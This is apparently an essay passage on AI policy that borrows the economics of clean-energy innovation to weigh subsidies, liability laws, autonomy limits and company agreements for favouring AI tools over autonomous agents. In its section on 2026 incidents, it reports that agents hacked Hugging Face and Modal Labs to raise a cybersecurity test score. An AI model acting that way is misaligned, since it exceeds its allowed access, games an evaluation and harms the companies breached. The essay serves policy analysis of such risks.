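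Whether the subsidy can end depends on how easily clean energy replaces dirty energy. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which clean energy use rises relative to dirty energy use when the relative price of clean energy falls by 1%. In the model, a temporary subsidy is enough if the elasticity is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of machines in production, and the environment starts in good enough condition. If α is one third, the threshold is 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, clean research continues without help but dirty energy use keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the economy needs both kinds of energy together, and only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster.

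For AI too, the effect of a subsidy depends on whether the subsidized tool replaces agents or is used with them. A tool that helps a doctor choose a treatment may replace an agent that would have chosen it. But Scientist AI used as a guardrail works with agents, so subsidizing it could increase demand for them.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the best policy combines a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with research subsidies, which change what people invent. A government that relied on the tax alone would have to set it too high. The equivalent for AI would be to make companies pay for the harm their agents do, and to fund research on alternatives separately.

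### What car makers did when fuel prices rose

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested these ideas on car patents from 1978 to 2005. They counted 18,652 "dirty" patents on internal combustion engines and 6,419 "clean" ones on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, from 3,423 companies and individual inventors. They included only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, to leave out trivial ones.

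Fuel prices often rise in many countries at once, when other things are changing too, so a simple comparison over time could mislead. Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each company, weighting each country's price by how important that market seemed to the company, judging by where it had filed patents in the past. A rise in American fuel tax therefore raised the price calculated for General Motors more than the price for a company that sold mostly in Japan. They then compared each company's patents with its fuel price in the previous year, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected all of them.

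Companies that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to produce more of whichever kind they already had many of, and to follow other inventors in the countries where their own inventors worked.

This is better evidence of increasing returns than anyone has for AI, and it also shows that prices can counteract those returns. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, finds ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices, though both researchers also worked on the car study. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because most are worth very little and some good inventions never get one. Companies probably responded because they expected high prices to last. They would have less reason to redesign an engine or an AI system in response to a rule they expected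 the next government to repeal.

Some of the dirty patents made petrol engines more efficient, but car makers used much of that progress to build larger and more powerful cars. Aghion and colleagues cite an estimate that the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose by 80%. AI companies could similarly respond to better guardrails by giving agents more permissions, until the risk returns to its original level.

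Comparing AI tools to electric cars and agents to petrol cars fails in three ways. A developer can turn a tool into an agent by adding a few lines of code, while an electric car can't be converted to petrol that easily. A government can tax petrol by the litre because it knows how much carbon each litre releases, but nobody knows the expected harm from an hour of an agent's work. Tools also leave users with work that an agent would have done, whereas an electric car takes its owner to the same place as a petrol car.

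### Research money and guaranteed customers

Public research money, such as Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero, can raise n, the basic payoff of a tool project. Because what researchers learn from a temporary grant lasts, the grant can have the effect of a permanent subsidy. In the case with a spillover of 0.8, where agents always win, raising n by 1 would cancel their intrinsic advantage and create a tipping point at 50%.

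But if agent developers could use 90% of the same improvement, the intrinsic advantage of agents would fall by only 0.1. Funders who want to change which design wins should therefore look for work that helps tools much more than agents, such as better ways for a doctor to question and compare an AI's advice. A larger language model that anyone can use would reduce the advantage of agents much less.

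A prize pays only for results, so a government can offer one without deciding which team or method is best. But a prize does little for a team that can't afford the research. Purchase commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, also reassure investors that the product will have users. The foundation in the earlier example decided against funding a non-agentic design because it thought even a working system had only a 10% chance of finding users. If a national health service promised to buy the system and that raised the chance to 60%, the expected benefit would rise from half the cost to three times the cost. A large public commitment may also lower the share that investors expect agents to get.

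The contract would have to define a non-agentic system carefully. Otherwise a company could deliver its usual agent with the permissions switched off.

### Making developers pay for what agents do

Liability makes the companies that build agents bear some of e, the harm that agents do to outsiders. This lowers the payoff of an agent project and so reduces d. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

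Suppose such a law costs each agent project 1 and the spillover is 0.8. Agents then have no intrinsic advantage, but if everyone already backs them, an agent project still pays 9 and a tool project 8.2, so the law alone wouldn't move investors. It would, however, make a switch to tools last if something else, such as a guarantee or an agreement, caused one. To cause the switch by itself, the law would have to cost each agent project more than 1.8.

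Companies may also find a cheap way to avoid the harm. If an agent project causes harm of 2 and a permission check that costs 0.1 prevents all of it, developers will add the check and keep building agents. The public would then be as safe as with tools, so there would be less reason to want a switch.

Different liability rules favour different designs. The draft SAFE AI Act focuses on actions, so it should cost developers of agents more than developers of systems that only give advice. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill (2026) would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence. Its definition of an AI model covers predictions and recommendations as well as actions, and victims would not have to show that no person was in control. A developer would therefore benefit from leaving the last step to a person only if that made a catastrophe less likely.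 This is probably the better rule for preventing catastrophes, but it favours advice-only systems less directly.

Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly to discourage hacking by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In Europe, incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate over a liability law after the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

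Victims can sue only if they find out who harmed them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Unclear wording in the EU law may be part of the reason. When fewer such incidents come to light, liability costs developers less and has less effect on what they do.

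### Limits on autonomy

A limit on autonomy lowers *a*, the basic payoff of an agent project, for the tasks the limit covers. If the law required the insurer in the earlier example to have a clerk check every reply, an agent would save no more time than a tool. Unlike liability, the limit takes effect before anyone gets hurt, and nobody has to calculate the harm. But it slows down harmless tasks, and a clerk who gets bored may approve every reply without checking it.

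Mitchell and colleagues would stop developers from building systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous systems, which people still partly control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Their proposal would still allow many agents, so it would affect how far the industry goes with them more than whether they win.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, require companies to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power, together with limits on how fast capabilities grow, to ban fully automated AI research. A ban would matter a great deal for the choice of design, because automated research could let the leading design quickly extend its lead.

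However, most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. The length of task the best agents can manage has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow 32-fold over those 18 months. As in the clean energy model, starting later would leave a larger gap to close.

### Agreements among companies

An agreement between companies changes the share of investment they expect agents to get, but not the payoff from either design. With the base numbers, companies that controlled more than 62.5% of investment could agree to build tools, and none would want to leave the agreement once all of them had switched. With a spillover of 0.8, however, each company could gain 0.2 by going back to agents, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties. Competition law might also forbid rivals from agreeing on what to build.

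The companies have so far discussed a slower pace rather than a different design. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories urge Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and say that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. An agreement to slow down could help Scientist AI indirectly by giving companies time to start over with a new design.

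### Did the incidents of 2026 change expectations?

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost 20 years. In July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

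Politicians responded quickly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in the American debate to the Mythos announcement, after months in which the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI. By September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026) cited the summer's incidents as grounds for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs cited the hacks as a reason for the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

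Some Trump administration officials seem to have become more worried about powerful AI, and people who already wanted strict rules gained a new argument for them. There is much less evidence that anyone changed their mind about whether agents will win. Google added agentic features to Google Maps in August and again in November. Venture investment in American AI companies fell sharply in the third quarter, to about $71 billion, but this probably reflects the timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's funding rounds. Without the money those two companies raised, the average for the first two quarters would have been only about $69 billion.

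The incidents may even have made some investors more confident in agents. An agent that can break out of a test and hack two companies is dangerous partly because it is so capable. After such an incident, an investor might expect agent projects to have higher legal costs but also to earn more, because agents seem able to do more valuable work than anyone thought.

### What could go wrong

Developers could turn a government-subsidised predictor into an agent by adding scaffolding, as they do with language models. A subsidy is therefore safer when combined with liability or limits on autonomy, which still apply after the conversion.

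Public funders may also choose a worse design, as Britain and France may have done with gas-graphite reactors. Suppose agents actually have an intrinsic advantage of 3 and do no extra harm. With no spillover, moving everyone to tools would cut each project's payoff from 12 to 9. No investor would switch back alone, because a lone agent project would have a payoff of only 8. The mistake would therefore persist after the subsidy ended, because of the same lock-in that allows a government to end it. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for small experiments first and committing more only if those succeed.

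Finally, a strict rule in one country may drive developers elsewhere. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* warns that European AI companies might leave for countries with simpler liability rules, and American labs worry that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. How much this matters depends on what the rule covers. Laboratories can move to avoid a ban on training certain models, but a rule about what companies may sell, or about harm to people in the country, also applies to foreign developers, at least if they have customers or property there. In the car study, fuel prices influenced companies through the markets where they sold cars, even if their headquarters were abroad.

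A large country acting alone could also change what others build. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that environmental regulation in rich countries alone may prevent a global disaster if clean energy can easily replace dirty energy. Max Tegmark makes a similar argument about AI in *The Hopium Wars*. He expects countries to adopt safety standards out of self-interest and then align them, as they did for medicines and aircraft, so that their companies can export more easily. The United States and China could then press other countries to adopt the standards too. But medicines and aircraft have to pass through customs, whereas a company can offer an AI agent over the internet, and anyone can copy a model that its developer has published.
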